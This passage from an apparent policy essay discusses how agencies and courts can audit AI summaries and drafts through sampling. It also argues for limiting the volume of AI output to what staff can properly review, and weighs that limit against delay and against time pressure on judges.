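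Agencies can audit the AI's work as well as the official's honesty. Ascher suggests running a model on the comments from past rules and comparing its summaries with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summaries of new comments against a sample that staff independently consider significant. Staff can also estimate how often the model fails by reading a random sample of comments. If it drops a serious point from 2 percent of comments, staff who read 150 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). They would still probably miss a particular engineer's letter, so an audit can show whether a tool is good enough to use, but not that the agency considered every comment.

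### Limiting volume to what people can check

All these methods use up the time that AI was supposed to save. Ascher therefore argues that the amount of AI text an agency produces should depend on how much its staff can properly review. If checking a draft ruling against the file takes eight hours and a court has 40 hours of checking time a week, it should issue no more than five AI-drafted rulings a week, however many the model can write. Ascher also wants more senior review where a mistake would do more harm.

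The experiments support this, since time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. But a strict limit would cause delay. Pakistani districts where more judges had JudgeGPT and training resolved more cases, and a strict limit could lose some of that gain. Managers could also get around the limit by deciding that checks that used to take eight hours now take two. DOGE in effect did this when it planned 12 minutes of human review for each proposed deletion.

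In Zhi's experiment, people with too little time wrote better essays when they used AI from the start. Making every judge decide before using AI could therefore worsen the reasoning in a court where judges have minutes for each case. If such a court can't reduce its caseload, it might let judges start from a draft in routine cases and require them to decide first in close ones. But a judge often discovers that a case is close only by working through it without a draft.
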